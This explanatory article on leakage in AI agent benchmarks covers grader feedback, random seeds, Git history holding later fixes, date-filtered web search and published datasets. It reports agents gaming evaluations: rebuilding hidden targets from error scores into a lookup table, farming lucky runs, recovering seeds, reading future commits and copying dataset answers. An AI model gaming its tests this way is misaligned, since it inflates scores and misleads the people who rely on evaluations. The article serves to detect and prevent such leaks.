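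We can't attribute the whole 11.6-point rise to leakage. The two models also write different replies, which lead to different follow-up questions, and the measure of responder leakage did not consistently favour either model. But the agent and the SQL writer were the same in both cases, so changing the simulated user alone changed the score. Two published results on such a benchmark are hard to compare if different models played the user.

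### Earlier findings in recommender systems

Researchers had already encountered this problem in conversational recommender systems, which ask a person about their tastes and then suggest something, such as a film. In a common form of evaluation, a simulated user has a target film, and the system succeeds if it recommends that film. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) examined such simulators, including iEvaLM, in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?* and found that the target sometimes appeared in the conversation history or the simulated user's replies, which inflated the scores. A system that reads the title in the conversation can recommend the film without learning anything about the user's tastes.

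*Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) still lists data leakage as one of three main weaknesses of prompt-based simulators, though it uses the term for a somewhat different fault, in which the simulated user repeats titles word for word from its profile history. Another weakness it lists is that simulated users accept most suggestions, whereas real users reject nearly half. This can make a recommender look better even without a leak.

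*Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2025) gives the simulated user no target. The user starts with general preferences and arrives at more specific ones during the conversation, so it has no target title to reveal. The evaluation then needs another way to judge success, and the proposed method includes separate measures of how well the system draws out the user's preferences.

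## How do rewards and graders' verdicts reach the agent?

A simulated user's replies can reveal the answer, and so can a grader's results. If the agent may submit again, even a bare "fail" helps by ruling out the answer it just gave, and a detailed result can be almost as useful as the answer file.

### Where the interface puts the reward

The `step` function that returns the observation and the reward together comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) made this interface popular. In its example code, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The library includes no agent and does not specify how one should connect to it.

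In Gymnasium, the library that succeeded Gym, the `step` function returns five values: the observation, the reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a dictionary called `info`. Gymnasium's *Env* reference page describes `info` as diagnostic information for debugging, learning and logging. It may hold "variables that are hidden from observations" or the separate terms that make up the reward. The older Gym documentation has the same wording. Both therefore allow a designer to put the reference answer in `info`.

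Only convention keeps these values away from the agent. In the introductory example in Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, a comment marks the line that picks a random action as the place for an "agent policy that uses the observation and info". A developer who adapts the example for a language model might therefore give the model the `info` dictionary, which other developers use for hidden variables.

This mistake was harder to make with older agents. In CartPole, an exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the observation is an array of four numbers, and a neural network built for four inputs stops with an error if it receives a fifth. A language model accepts any text, so a harness that prints the whole return value into the prompt runs without error, and the agent sees the reward and `info` along with the observation.

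End-of-episode flags can also reveal the verdict. Suppose a harness stops the run as soon as the agent's answer is right and otherwise prompts it for another action. A further prompt then reveals that the last answer was wrong, even if the harness never shows the agent a reward.

### Rewards inside the observation

Some newer libraries put the reward inside the observation object. In OpenEnv, for example, which runs agent environments as servers, the `step` function returns a single observation containing both the reward and the end-of-episode signal, according to Hugging Face's *Concepts* page for the library. Hugging Face's *Core API* reference lists `done`, `reward` and `metadata` as fields of the base observation class, before developers add their own.

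At the refund desk, a developer might add a field called `output` for the text that the agent should read. The following invented example shows two ways to turn the observation into text:

```
obs = environment.step(action)

obs.output    # Fault report filed.
str(obs)      # done=False reward=0.5 metadata={} output='Fault report filed.'
```

The second version leaks the running score even though the developer printed only "the observation".

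OpenEnv environments with this design do not necessarily leak. The server's reply has a separate field for the reward, and the client's result object lists the reward separately from "what the agent can see". According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the training software calls `step` and collects rewards, while the agent acts only through tools. In simulation mode, however, the agent's tool calls also pass through `step`, so some code must still remove the reward before the model reads the result.

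A developer often has to write that code. The *openenv env* page of verifiers, a library that connects environments to language models, requires a function that converts each OpenEnv observation into messages. The function must return at least one message, and each message must have a role and content. None of the listed requirements concerns the reward. The agent framework CAMEL-AI keeps the reward and `info` outside its observation class. But that class has a metadata field too, so a developer could still put hidden values in it.

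### How much a verdict reveals

Suppose an agent has to decide which of 20 customers are entitled to a refund. The reference answer is a list of 20 hidden yes/no items, so there are

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible answer keys. The agent has no idea which is right, but it may submit as often as it likes.

If the grader marks each yes/no item right or wrong, one submission reveals the whole answer key. The agent can answer "yes" to everything, change the items marked wrong, and get a perfect score on the second submission.

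If the grader returns only the total number of correct items, the agent can still work out a 20-item key in 20 submissions. It again begins with "yes" for every item. It then changes the first item to "no", and the total rises by one if the change was right and falls by one if it was wrong. After testing 19 items this way, it can deduce the last one from the original total, so its 21st submission can be entirely correct.

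A cleverer agent could need fewer submissions by changing several items at once. But each total can take only 21 values. Four totals can therefore distinguish at most $21^4 = 194{,}481$ keys, so no method is guaranteed to identify the key from fewer than five totals.

If the grader returns only pass or fail, each failure rules out just one key. An agent that knows none of the answers may need more than a million submissions, and about half that many on average. If the agent has worked out 17 of the items and is unsure about three, only eight keys remain, and it will pass within eight submissions. Pass-or-fail feedback is therefore most useful to agents that can already do most of the task.

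A numerical error score can reveal even more than a yes/no mark. Suppose the hidden target is a single number and the grader reports how far off the agent was. The agent submits 0 and learns that the error is 3.2, so the target must be 3.2 or −3.2. It submits 3.2, and the next error shows which is right. If each case has many hidden values and the grader reports one combined error, the agent needs more submissions, but each result gives it another equation relating those values.

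### Hidden targets and hidden test names

During the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, an agent used the grader's feedback to reconstruct hidden targets. The task was to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the grader returned the absolute error for each case. The agent treated these errors as equations, recovered the targets over more than 400 submissions, and put them in a lookup table. The table scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165.

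Hiding the targets in a separate container would not have helped, because the agent did not have to open a forbidden file. ByteDance found the problem during construction and stress tests, not in its published results. It revised or excluded the affected tasks, and sometimes reduced or combined the feedback.

Zarov and colleagues found a different kind of detailed verdict in SWE-rebench V2, a collection of software-repair tasks that they used for training. After every failed submission, the environment listed the name and status of each hidden test. Programmers usually name a test after the behaviour it checks, so a name such as `test_refund_rejected_after_90_days` (an invented example) can reveal a requirement that the bug report leaves out. The status shows whether the agent has met that requirement.

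This leak gives away less than the marked list of refunds. Changing a wrong "yes" to "no" takes no skill, whereas an agent that knows which test failed still has to write code that passes it. The test names still spare the agent part of the diagnosis and let it concentrate on the behaviour the grader checks. Zarov and colleagues changed the environment to report only correctness, scores and counts. An agent can still learn from a count, but more slowly.

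Such leaks seem to be rare in ordinary benchmark runs. Shao and colleagues traced the leak or fault behind 352 runs with misleading scores and attributed none to feedback from the grader. They also found no such leaks in AutoLab's 36 tasks. One likely reason is that many benchmarks grade a run only once, after the agent has finished. Some cases may also have been missed, because they rank this among the hardest exposures to detect. The submitted code can look normal, and the evidence is spread over many submissions.

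### Retrying until the grader says yes

An agent can benefit from a verdict without learning anything about the answer, simply by using it to decide when to stop. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try. If it may try up to $k$ times and the grader announces when it has succeeded, its chance of success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^k$$

With four tries, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$. The agent is no better at the task, because if it made the same four attempts without a verdict and submitted one at random, its chance would still be 30%.

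The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that every task is equally hard. If the agent always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't raise its score. Real agents fall between these two cases, so correcting a published score for retries requires the results of the individual attempts.

The 76% is valid if reported as pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. Comparing it with another agent's single-attempt score is misleading, and so is attributing the extra 46 points to the agent's ability to correct itself.

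Several early papers on self-correction reported that language models gave better answers when asked to review and revise their work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) pointed out that some of these experiments used the correct labels to decide when to stop. The model got another chance only if its first answer was wrong, so revising could fix wrong answers but never spoil right ones. Without the labels, the models tested often changed right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy on reasoning problems did not improve and sometimes fell.

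On multiple-choice questions, the labels help even a model that only guesses. With five options, a model that never repeats a rejected answer will be right within three guesses 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a single guess.

Huang and colleagues' finding that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning is out of date as a claim about what models can do. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that correction works well with reliable outside feedback, and that extensive training can also make it work. In the same year, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to improve their own answers to mathematics and programming problems with no outside signal at test time. Correct answers supplied the reward only during training, so the improvement was a real gain in ability.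 Huang and colleagues' objection to the experiments still holds, because any claim of self-correction depends on whether the model received a signal that its first answer was wrong.

A harness can also allow retries by accident. Zarov and colleagues report that one fault in their training environments let an agent submit again after receiving a grade. They added a lock to the shared software, and 48 environments adopted the version with the lock. That number doesn't show how many environments had an agent that exploited the fault.

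### Lucky runs and visible seeds

Retrying also raises scores when the result depends on chance. In one EdgeBench task, an agent wrote a program to play NetHack, a dungeon game that is different each time it is played. The agent removed a fixed random seed from its program because more varied results would give it a better chance of one very high score. Across 311 submissions the average score was 484 and the best was 1,501.

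Hiding the scores from the agent would not entirely solve this problem, because EdgeBench uses the highest score from any evaluation as the final score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) explains that these evaluations include some run at fixed intervals, whose results the agent is not shown. With a noisy grader, the highest score tends to rise with the number of evaluations, whether or not the agent sees the results.

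The opposite mistake is to remove chance. A program generates its "random" values from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. An early version of an EdgeBench task about a two-legged walking robot tested every submission on a single episode with the same seed. Agents could use the returned scores to tune the robot for that one course. One robot scored 301.5 on the grader's episode but averaged about 12 over 100 others.

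A visible seed can reveal rewards that the agent has not yet earned. Shao and colleagues constructed a test in which an agent searched about 200,000 seeds to learn which options gave the highest rewards. The test was a bandit task, in which the agent sees a list of numbers describing the situation in each round, chooses an option and receives a reward that depends on hidden parameters. An agent that doesn't exploit the seed has to estimate these parameters from experience, which means spending some rounds on options that turn out to be poor.

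The harness passed the seed as a command-line setting that the agent could see. One agent wrote the seed, 42, directly into its program. Another searched for the seed and accepted a candidate only when its first situation matched the real one to within $10^{-12}$. With the right seed, it could regenerate the hidden parameters, and the score rose from about 0.4 for a genuine strategy to a perfect 1.0.

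Seeds are visible because researchers need them to repeat experiments. Gymnasium stores the current seed in an environment attribute called `np_random_seed`. If the agent's code runs in the same program as the environment, it may be able to read the seed there without searching for it.

### When feedback is part of the task

In the bandit task, the reward for the chosen option is a legitimate observation, because the agent would have nothing to learn from without it. The leak is the seed, which also reveals the rewards for options the agent has not tried.

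EdgeBench, which measures learning over longer periods, also gives agents feedback on purpose, because human experts learn from failed tests, experimental results and the judgements of others. Its agents can run their own tests as often as they like and submit work to a separate grader that holds the hidden cases. Depending on the task, the grader's reply may include a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Limits on the number and frequency of submissions make it harder for an agent to extract the hidden cases from these replies.

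How much feedback an agent can safely receive depends on whether the grader checks the whole task or only a sample of it. In a theorem-proving task, the agent can use the proof checker freely, because a proof that passes a sound checker is valid however many attempts it took. In the cylinder task, the hidden cases are only a sample of the flows the agent should be able to predict. An agent that learns the targets for those cases can pass without being able to predict any others.

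Shao and colleagues make a similar distinction in their rules for auditing MLS-Bench. An agent may run the evaluator that comes with a task and use its scores to adjust its method. They call the result misleading only if there is evidence that the agent fitted its submission directly to the graded labels or used some other shortcut.

To interpret a score obtained with feedback, readers need to know what the grader returned, how many submissions it accepted, and whether the final score is the last result or the best. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) gives much of this information for each of its tasks. In a geophysics task from EdgeBench, the grader accepts a submission at most once every 36 minutes during a 12-hour run, which allows about 20 submissions. On most of the paper's tasks the agent keeps its best result, but on two from MLS-Bench it gets no feedback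 and the grader scores the final file once. An agent could work out the refund key from total counts in 20 submissions, so such a limit offers little protection if a task has only a few hidden items.

Scoring the finished work on cases the agent could not see also helps. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, grades most results on both the examples given to the agent and a hidden set. The average difference between the two scores measures how much scores on the visible examples overstate performance.

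OWE-Bench also measures how well the visible examples identify the best of several attempts. It takes the attempt with the highest visible score and compares its hidden score with that of a random attempt and that of the attempt that is really best:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{\text{selected}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here each $S$ is an average score on the hidden cases. In the example with four tries, a random attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and a perfect choice among the four succeeds 76% of the time. If choosing by the visible examples raised success to 53%, the share would be one half. The agent could then get half the benefit of retrying by using evidence it was allowed to see, but would need the grader's verdict to get the rest.

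## How do future commits and later events get into a task?

Many benchmarks set their tasks at a moment in the past so that the designers already know the outcome. A fixed bug comes with a working fix and tests for it, and a finished election has a known winner. But the designers build the environment later, from material that has changed since that moment, so the agent can sometimes read what happened next. In coding tasks, the later material is usually in the project's version history. In forecasting and trading tasks, it is in web pages, search rankings and price tables.

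### What Git keeps

Most software projects record changes with a program called Git. A commit is a saved version of the whole project, and each commit points back to the one before it. A branch is a name for the newest commit in a line of work and moves forward as programmers add commits. A tag is a name that stays on one commit, usually a release such as "version 5.3". A remote is the stored address of another copy of the project, for example on GitHub. Git also keeps a reflog, a local list of the commits that each branch pointed to earlier.

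Commits point only to earlier commits, so an agent that starts from the old version can find the later commit with the fix only if something else still leads to it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, published the script that prepared a SWE-bench task from the Django project. Shortened and with explanations added, its main steps are:

```
git clone (Django on GitHub)     copy the project with its whole history
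git reset --hard 3a9f192         go back to the commit before the repair
git remote remove origin         delete the stored GitHub address
```

The first command copies everything up to the day someone builds the environment, including the repair. The second moves the files and the current branch back to the old version but deletes no commits. The third removes the GitHub address and branch names but leaves the tags. If Django released a new version after the repair, the tag for that release leads back to the repair, and the agent can find it by running `git log --all`, which lists the commits behind every branch and tag.

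Deleting the tags would not have been enough. The reflog still points to the newest commit from before the reset, and `git fsck --lost-found` searches for commits that can no longer be reached from any branch or tag.

Epoch AI warned about both tags and nameless commits in its post before the problem became known. It thought the models of the time were unlikely to cheat this way but that future ones might. It left the history in place so that its copies of the environments would match the official ones.

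### The discovery in SWE-bench Verified

In September 2025, a report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker described a run in which Claude 4 Sonnet worked on pytest-6202, a task from the Python testing tool pytest. The project was at version 5.2.4, but its repository still contained tags for later releases. The agent found that the bug had been fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix.

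Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had thought their existing code hid later history, and they corrected the containers. They had read many transcripts without noticing the problem, and thought that only recent models had begun to exploit it. They also said it had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but they based this on a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check older transcripts.

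Two months later, SWE-bench (2025) published a check of the submissions to its leaderboards. A script ignored comments and any extra files the agent had edited, then searched the rest for a word-for-word copy of the human repair. On SWE-bench Verified, the average submission matched the human repair in 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of 500, and the highest figure was 13%. These figures leave out one submission that matched in 78.7% of cases, apparently because someone had uploaded the wrong file. That file held 2,236 answers, and only 16 of the 500 for SWE-bench Verified matched. The team now plans to query any submission above 20%.

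These figures make wholesale copying unlikely, but they don't show how often agents looked at later commits. Many small bugs have one obvious repair, so an agent that hasn't seen it will sometimes match it exactly. An agent that reads the repair and writes its own version won't match it exactly.

Correcting the official containers also did not fix the older copies that people ran. IQuestLab, a model developer, later tested its coding model on SWE-bench Verified without cleaning the commit history, and its agent looked up commits that contained the fixes. Outsiders could verify this because the lab had published its transcripts.

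### The same fault in other collections

A coding model that the company Poolside was training rose to about 64% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but its results on other benchmarks had not jumped. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model had been reading the fixes in the project history. In one Ansible task, it searched all commits for `ensure_type`, picked the most relevant result and displayed the complete change.

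Adams and colleagues then checked related benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues found further cases in their audit of training environments.

| Task collection | What remained available | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-SWE-bench | Later history | Adams and colleagues |
| SWE-PolyBench | Later history, if someone builds the containers from the published code; the ready-made containers are clean | Adams and colleagues |
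| SWE-bench Multilingual | Tags that may lead to the repair; other branches are gone | Adams and colleagues |
| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | The full history, including the repair | Zarov and colleagues |
| MiMo coding tasks | The finished code on the main branch, in 519 of 2,698 tasks | Zarov and colleagues |
| SWE-smith | The correct code in the last commit | Zarov and colleagues |

SWE-smith differs from the other cases because its answer is in a past commit. Its tasks start from working code, and a program inserts a bug. The environment applied the bug as an edit without committing it, so the last commit still held the correct version. Running `git diff`, which compares the current files with the last commit, showed exactly what the bug had changed, and running `git checkout --` restored the original code and solved the task. Both commands are common, and a programmer might well run `git diff`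 before starting work without meaning to look for the answer.

A benchmark made from private code can have the same problem. Superconductor, a company that built one from its own pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review), found that agents could get the answers from the repository's history. To prevent this, the company had to remove remotes, other branches and tags, temporary pointers, reflog entries and unreachable commits. Keeping code private makes it less likely that a model has memorised the answers, but an agent can still read whatever the repository contains.

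Later code can also enter a container as an installed program. Cursor describes a 2019 task about jq, a command-line data processor, in which the container held a later copy of jq with the bug already fixed. An agent can run the same input through the fixed version and its own, and edit its code until the outputs match. Commit history was the more common route in Cursor's audit, where Claude Opus 4.8 Max searched it in 9% of its runs.

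Removing later commits from a repository's history does not help much if the agent can download them again. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later commits from OpenSWE, one audit found that 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the repair from GitHub. The average reward was 0.58 in these sessions and 0.05 in the others. The two groups may have worked on different tasks, so fetching may not explain the whole gap. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 perfect rewards came from sessions that had fetched material over the network.

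The earlier history is a legitimate observation, since a programmer working at the time would have had it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organisation now keeps this history but removes all history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access.

### Old web pages with new contents

Forecasting benchmarks have a similar problem, with web pages in place of commits. The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait. This can take months or years, so researchers often use questions with known answers and restrict the agent to information from before a cut-off date. If the agent can search the web, they usually enforce the cut-off with the search engine's date filter.

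El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether such filters work. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and used each question's opening date as the cut-off. For each question, they collected about 100 pages through Google's date filter and about 100 through DuckDuckGo's. A language model then scored each page from 0 (nothing useful from after the cut-off) to 4 (the page reveals the answer).

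About a third of the pages contained information from after the cut-off. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Counting pages with strong but incomplete evidence raises these figures to 71% and 81%. Two people labelled 134 of the pages, and the model's score matched theirs in 76% of cases, with most disagreements between neighbouring scores. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the errors are too small for the leakage to be rare.

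Some pages had changed since they were published. For a question from November 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database from 2017 whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. Another result was a 2016 article whose own text contained no later information, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page does not solve this, since one page with a "last updated" date of 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.

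A page can also reveal an answer by omitting an event. One question, opened in 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The filter let through a timeline of relations between the two countries that ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that the answer was no.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

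$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The test used 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after the knowledge cut-off of the model tested, gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information. With only the pages that scored 3 or 4, it improved to 0.108. With only the pages that revealed the answer, it did slightly worse, at 0.129, apparently because it had less supporting evidence and sometimes misread a passage.

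This probably overstates the inflation in an ordinary benchmark. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally accompany them. But the clean pages barely improved the score, so an apparent benefit from search on these questions would have come mainly from the leaks.

A search engine's ranking can also leak later information, even if every page it returns is old and unedited. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*) searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A present-day search engine ranks old pages using current information about what matters. Paleka and colleagues treat such examples as strong hints of leakage, because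 they can't see how the engine would have ranked the pages at the time.

Filtering out pages that mention later events may bias the test in another way. Suppose an article gave good reasons to expect the wrong outcome, and its publisher later added the result. A forecaster at the time would have read the article, but the filter removes it before the agent can see it.

### Questions that hint at their own answers

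A forecasting question can reveal its answer before the agent searches for anything. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could be certain of a "no" until 2040.

The same happens if a benchmark includes only questions that have already been resolved. Suppose a question asks whether some event will happen before a deadline $D$, and researchers run the test at an earlier date $S$. By then, the question can have an answer only if the event has happened, so

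$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{resolved by } S) = 1$$

however unlikely the event seemed at first. Some questions work the other way round. In 2021, one could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question appeared in a test in 2025 with a known answer, the answer had to be no.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had been resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Replacing the stored answer with a wrong one exposes many other leaks but would miss this one, because the hint comes from the designers' choice of questions and the wording of the question stays the same.

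Questions written from later news reports have a similar weakness, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One generated question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On the yes/no questions in that dataset, even weak classifiers were more than 80% accurate.

### A sealed archive of the news

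*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tries to close these routes while still letting agents search. It replays January to March 2026 one day at a time. Agents forecast the answers to 330 questions, revise their forecasts as news arrives, and, as part of the task, learn each outcome once the question is resolved.

The agents search 7.36 million articles from Common Crawl News instead of the live web. The archive stores each article as it was when captured, so later edits cannot appear in the text. A new day's articles enter an agent's folder only when the agent moves the simulation forward, and the search tool rejects later dates. The sandbox blocks all internet access except the connection to the model. The model that helps rank search results finished training in mid-2025, so its rankings cannot reflect the events of 2026.

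Goel and colleagues had first tried Brave's search service with a date limit. On the simulated date of January 30, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. One result was dated January 9, but its preview text named all three medallists in the race, which took place on February 8.

The questions also needed checking. One was about which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The official notice named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 searched the web and found that public evidence had pointed to Mexico since November 2025, so Goel and colleagues discarded the question. They started with more than 10,000 articles and kept 330 questions.

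The best agent, GPT-5.5, had an accuracy of 25%. A score that low is compatible with a well-sealed test but doesn't prove the test was sealed, because the filtering also removed easy questions. The published experiments vary factors such as search and the number of agents but keep the safeguards on, so they don't measure how much a leak would have raised the scores.

The questions may still contain some information about the future, because a language model wrote them from articles containing the answers. For example, "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" implies that somebody was sworn in. DeepSeek V4 Pro often lost points by predicting outcomes such as "no new appointment". An agent that knew how the questions were written could have avoided some of those answers without knowing more about politics.

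### Hindsight in market data

Researchers usually test trading agents with a backtest, a simulation on past prices. In finance, using information from after the simulated decision is called look-ahead bias. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) gives the basic rule that a trade at time $t$ may depend only on information available at $t$.

An ordinary-looking number can break this rule. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a centred moving average, which smooths a price by averaging it with its neighbours on both sides. Over three days, it is

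$$m_t = \frac{p_{t-1} + p_t + p_{t+1}}{3}$$

Suppose a share cost 100 yesterday and costs 100 today, and the data table gives today's three-day centred average as 110. The agent can calculate tomorrow's price as $3 \times 110 - 100 - 100 = 130$. A developer who checks only the row dates would miss this, because the table doesn't list tomorrow's price.

Old figures can change as well. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original numbers, so an agent simulating trades in 2000 may read figures that were first published two years later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) therefore calls for historical data that reproduces what was available on each date, including the original values of any figures later revised.

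Dates can also be too coarse. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that databases with imprecise timestamps can feed later information into historical searches. If a record gives only the day, an agent trading at 10 a.m. may read an announcement from that afternoon. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) avoids this by releasing headlines according to the minute of publication, and it replays every run to check for look-ahead.

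An agent that has to find its own data may itself bring in later information. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), agents collect data from the open web and build their own backtests. Programs then check the data and the backtests, and fail any run that used information before it was available.

### Hindsight in the model's weights

Even a perfect archive controls only what the agent reads. A model may also have learned what happened from training data that postdates the simulated date. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls leakage through the agent's inputs feature leakage and leakage through the model's training parametric leakage. Feature leakage is observation leakage, while parametric leakage is training contamination, like GPT-5.2's memory of a later Django release in OpenAI's audit. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) describes a model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central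 bank. The model may already have learned from its training data that inflation rose afterward, so it would not need to infer this from the statement.

Zarov and colleagues saw a possible case in a cricket-betting environment. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% expected from a calibrated market, meaning one whose odds match how often each result occurs. They call this consistent with hindsight from training. The gap of 4.3 percentage points could also come from skill or luck, though luck becomes less plausible as the number of bets grows. With 100 independent bets at similar odds, the standard error would be about 4.9 points, so luck could easily explain the gap. With 2,000 bets, it would be about 1.1 points, and luck would be a poor explanation.

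Evaluators often look for this kind of memory by comparing results from before and after the end of a model's training data. *Profit Mirage* found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% after that date, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026). *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* notes that such a comparison cannot by itself separate leakage from skill. Memory is a natural explanation for the drop, but the market may also have been harder to trade later.

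It isn't always clear where a model's training data ends. GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They note that the answer may have been a guess, because reports in October had already discussed a visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, since weights that no longer change cannot contain information about later events.

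Even then, the scaffold can give the model information about later events. The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, although the model's own knowledge ended in November 2024. In a backtest set before the inauguration, this would be an observation leak.

Some designers try to keep a model from using what it remembers by disguising the period. Zarov and colleagues slightly altered the historical storms in an insurance simulator so that agents could not identify the season. Other researchers hide company names and dates from trading agents. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) instead adjusts how the model generates its answer, to keep its memory of a share's price from affecting how it reads the information it is given.

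Hiding a company's name limits the model's access to what happened later, but it also takes away legitimate background knowledge about the company. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports a case in which this background knowledge distracted the model more than hindsight helped it. Hiding names can therefore leave a score unchanged or raise it, even if the model had been using hindsight.

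## How do searching agents find a benchmark's own answers on the web?

A forecasting agent can look up the outcome of an old question because somebody has since reported it. On other benchmarks, a searching agent may find the test itself during a run, because researchers publish the questions and answers so that others can run the same evaluation. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) call this search-time contamination and define it as retrieving clues to an answer that derive from the evaluation set itself. An encyclopedia article that contains the answer doesn't count, because it would exist without the benchmark.

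### From a published dataset to the agent's context

Suppose a benchmark includes the question of which ship's surgeon first described a particular orchid. The designers expect the agent to work this out from old journals and plant collections. They publish the question and its answer as one row of a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

Designers can gate a dataset so that people have to request access, but anyone with access can upload an open copy. Other people may print a question as a sample in a paper or discuss it on a forum. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, two sets of expert-level questions, are both gated on Hugging Face, but Han and colleagues still found open copies that other users had posted.

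A search engine indexes one of these pages. When the agent searches for the whole question or a long phrase from it, the copy is likely to rank near the top because few other pages contain the same wording. The preview text in the search results may include the answer, and if it doesn't, the agent can open the page. In one run on Humanity's Last Exam, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset, and submitted that one instead.

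Removing a benchmark from a model's training data doesn't stop a searching agent from finding its answers on the web. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a benchmark released after a model's training ended is still vulnerable, and that a private test set becomes vulnerable as soon as someone puts it online. They treat this contamination as a property of a run, not of a benchmark. The same question can be compromised in one evaluation but not another, depending on what the agent could reach and what it retrieved.

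### The first measurements

Han and colleagues tested three Perplexity search agents in May and June 2025: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. The agents answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA, and GPQA's science questions (four times per agent). The researchers logged every source and counted a question as contaminated if a source's address contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

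By this count, contamination affected about 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam for all three agents, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA, and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA. The test missed copies on other sites or under other names. Because it looked for the letters "hle", it would also have counted unrelated Hugging Face pages that matched on a word like "athletes".

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every contaminated question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant because so few questions were contaminated. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions.

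These comparisons use different questions, and the contaminated ones may have been easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for Sonar Deep Research that was not visible in the first comparison.

A 15-point fall on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point. Search as a whole had a much larger effect, roughly tripling Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Han and colleagues argue that even small errors matter when models have similar scores, citing two OpenAI models only 2.2 points apart. Half a point would not have reversed the order of those two, but it could for models with closer scores.

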